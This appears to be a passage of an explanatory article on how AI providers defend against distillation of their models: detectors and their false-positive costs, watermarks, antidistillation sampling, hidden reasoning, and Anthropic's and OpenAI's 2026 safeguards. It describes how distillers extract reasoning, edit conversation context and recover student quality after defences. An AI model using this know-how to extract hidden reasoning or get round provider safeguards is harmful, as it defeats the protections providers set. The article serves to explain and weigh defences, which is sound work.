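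Zeroth-order optimisation is easier for providers to detect than distillation. BAR sends each training photograph about 37,000 times with slightly different borders, which no ordinary customer has a reason to do. A customer distilling the model sends 160 different photographs, which looks like ordinary use. Providers have good reason to block near-identical images, because attackers trying to fool a classifier send them too. They would struggle to tell an honest customer tuning a border from such an attacker.

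Even an accurate detector can block many honest requests if extraction is rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it blocks 900 attempts and 999 honest requests. For a programming agent that makes 50 requests per task, the same false-positive rate would interrupt about 5% of tasks if the errors were independent.

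A flagged account can face a larger penalty than one refused request. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). How many belong to honest users is unknown. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says distillers exploit most often. Genuine students and small firms have to pass the same checks.

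Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, think it more promising to examine groups of related queries than single answers. A researcher and a distiller who want the steps of a proof send the same request, so a provider can't withhold the steps from only one of them. They object that current detection seems to work only in hindsight, though that may already be out of date. According to Xu, Anthropic reported a month later that it had dealt with some accounts less than two hours after they began.

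### Marks that a copy inherits

A watermark doesn't prevent copying, but it may let the provider prove afterwards that a model is a copy. In one common design for text, the provider secretly picks half of the vocabulary and makes the model choose words from that half slightly more often. A student trained on the text picks up some of the same preference. If $k$ of the $n$ words that a suspect model writes come from the chosen half, the provider computes

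$$z = \frac{k - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

which is the excess over one half, measured in standard errors. For a student that uses the chosen words 52% of the time, $z$ is 1.3 after 1,000 words, which proves nothing, and 12.6 after 100,000, which is far beyond chance.

For a classifier, the provider can return a secretly chosen wrong label for one query in 200 and later check whether a suspect model repeats those mistakes. Honest users lose up to half a percentage point of accuracy. The training data for a copy made with 60,000 queries would include about 300 wrong labels, but the EuroSAT student's would include fewer than one on average. The check would therefore detect large copies but not small adaptations, which is roughly what a provider should want. If a customer only tunes an input prompt, there is no copy to examine, though the wrong labels would add errors to the search for a better prompt.

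Javaheri and colleagues point out that subtle patterns in text are often fragile, as research on watermarks has shown. Even a mark that survives can be ambiguous, because it could reach a model through AI-generated text on web pages rather than through the API. The provider would probably also need account records to win a lawsuit.

Fingerprinting doesn't change the API's answers, so it doesn't make the service worse for honest users. The provider collects inputs on which its model makes unusual mistakes, such as the shaded meadow labelled as forest, and checks whether the suspected copy makes the same mistakes. This works best on copies that closely reproduce the original's behaviour, which distilled students usually don't. The more accurate a EuroSAT student is on the customer's task, the fewer of CLIP's mistakes it can share.

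### Text that teaches less

Antidistillation methods alter the text itself so that students learn less from it. They mainly target reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), by Savani and colleagues, introduced the best-known method. The provider keeps a small proxy model to stand in for the student. Before the API model writes each token, the provider estimates how much training on each candidate token would harm the proxy, and makes the harmful ones more likely.

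Write $s(y;\phi)$ for the probability that the proxy, with weights $\phi$, gives to token $y$, and $g$ for the gradient of the proxy's loss on some task, such as mathematics. Training the proxy on $y$ moves its weights along $\nabla \ln s(y;\phi)$, which changes the loss at the rate

$$\Delta(y) = g \cdot \nabla \ln s(y;\phi) \approx \frac{\ln s(y;\phi+\epsilon g) - \ln s(y;\phi)}{\epsilon}$$

The right-hand side is a finite difference, the same tool that zeroth-order optimisation uses. Here it is cheap, because two passes through the proxy give $\Delta$ for the whole vocabulary. The API model then draws its next token from

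$$\tilde p(y) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\ln p(y)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(y)\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the sampling temperature and $\lambda$ the strength of the defence. Suppose that $\tau = 1$, that three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and that $\lambda\Delta$ is −1, 1 and 0. The new probabilities are 0.19, 0.72 and 0.09. The API model now usually writes its second choice.

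According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), raising $\lambda$ also makes the API model worse, but the student's quality falls faster. For the same loss of accuracy in the API model, students do substantially worse under this method than when the provider raises the sampling temperature.

Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths of the defence, which cut the API model's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All the students were worse than normal straight after distillation. But companies usually then train their models with reinforcement learning, and after this step the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered text. They also beat a model trained with reinforcement learning but no distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, because it made the API model a very bad teacher.

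Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service. The experiment covered only mathematics and used a student with half a billion parameters, so its results may not hold for larger models. The finding is still a serious problem for the method, because honest users bear the loss in every case and a determined distiller may hardly notice.

Later methods try to reduce the harm to honest users. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of each trace, so that the rest stays coherent. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that accuracy is too narrow a measure of the damage, because a trace can end in the right answer and still be awkward to read. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewritten traces reduced students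 to about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, which is near random guessing, but that swapping only 30 tokens per trace had little effect. Javaheri and colleagues say that all the earlier studies they knew of measured students before any reinforcement learning, so strong results like this one need retesting after that training.

The effect of these defences on zeroth-order optimisation seems to be untested. A customer who tunes a prompt for a text model doesn't train on the traces, but needs the API model for every later answer. A defence that lowers the model's quality by 10% would therefore affect this customer for as long as they use the prompt, while someone distilling a student model would encounter the altered text only during training.

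### Anthropic's measures of October 2026

Claude, GPT and Gemini models already hide their full reasoning and return a summary, and a lot of recent work therefore aims to keep that reasoning hidden. This does not hinder zeroth-order optimisation, which needs only a score for each prompt, so hiding the reasoning is one of the few defences that mainly affect distillation.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates from early evidence that distillers now get about 90 to 99% less data than before the company's new defences. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company describing the change as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The estimate therefore covers reasoning, not ordinary answers, and can include only the distillation that Anthropic recognises.

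The difference between a 90% and a 99% fall could decide whether distillers still have enough data. If they had been collecting 100 billion reasoning tokens, a 90% fall would leave 10 billion, more than the roughly 4 billion that Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1 into smaller models. A 99% fall would leave 1 billion.

One defence limits how developers can edit a conversation. Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning as an encrypted thinking block, which the developer sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. According to the help page *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before the block have changed since Claude produced it. If they have, the request fails unless the developer has agreed to let the API discard the block. Anthropic describes editing this earlier context as a common technique in illicit distillation.

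Another defence is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, which Xu reports wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, if the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. This should add at most about 0.1% to an honest user's average bill, so the interruptions are probably a bigger problem than the charges.

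OpenAI took similar steps. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. In OpenAI's automated tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to webindia123. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they do not measure how much data real distillers collect.

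### How much the hidden reasoning protects

Anthropic also found that students trained on complete reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, while those trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%, as Xu reports. The gap of 8.6 points, or 43 tasks, is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of such a difference over 500 tasks is about 2.7 points.

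The share of the benefit that summaries withhold depends on the student's score before distillation, which Xu's report does not give. If the student started at 60%, summaries delivered 11.8 of a possible 20.4 points, more than half the benefit. If it started at 70%, they delivered 1.8 of 10.4 points, about a sixth. Either way, a student that scores 71.8% is a capable programming model, so hiding the reasoning slows a distiller down but does not stop the student from learning the skill.

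Further training may also close the gap. Javaheri and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, students that had learned from the information in summaries did about as well on hard mathematics problems as those that had learned from full traces. This held for an open teacher and for two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. In OpenAI's own study, however, students learned cybersecurity tasks better from exact traces than from summaries, and webindia123 reports that the advantage persisted after additional reinforcement learning when the students could use more computing per answer.

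These results don't necessarily conflict. Javaheri and colleagues used students with at most 3 billion parameters, and mathematics problems suit reinforcement learning because a program can easily check the answers. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's extra training was light, and a longer run might have narrowed its gap too. Hidden reasoning probably protects most against distillers who can't afford much training of their own. The companies that American providers worry about most can afford it, although new limits on their access to chips may change this.

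### The burden on developers

Preserved thinking affects honest developers because many of them edit conversations for ordinary reasons. A long-running agent may replace old messages with a summary to save space, add reminders, or gain and lose tools as its task changes. Software that makes these edits can now produce errors. Developers can avoid the errors by letting the API discard the thinking blocks, but Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap. It warns that Claude may then generate significantly more output, which developers pay for.

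Anthropic has added features for shortening conversations and changing tools, and says that unedited histories are also cheaper and faster to process. It introduced the rule in stages. On models such as Claude Opus 5.5, the rule covers only accounts created since 31 August, where Anthropic sees the most abuse, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it covers everyone. Established developers whose software edits histories therefore have to change it before they can use the newest models. A related rule lets only the account that created a thinking block use it. This also benefits honest users, because someone who obtains a leaked transcript can't access the private information in the reasoning.

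O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning more generally. Users pay for the reasoning tokens, and the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so hiding it can let a faulty process run for longer. Summaries partly address this because they still show roughly what the agent is doing, and O'Shei accepts that even full reasoning isn't completely reliable. But a developer investigating why an agent deleted the wrong files may need the detail that a summary omits.

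Defences also cost the provider revenue, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens, according to Xu. A provider that does nothing keeps this income and saves the cost of the defences. Anthropic also warns that distillers can move to a less protected model, in which case its developers would have rewritten their software for little overall reduction in distillation.
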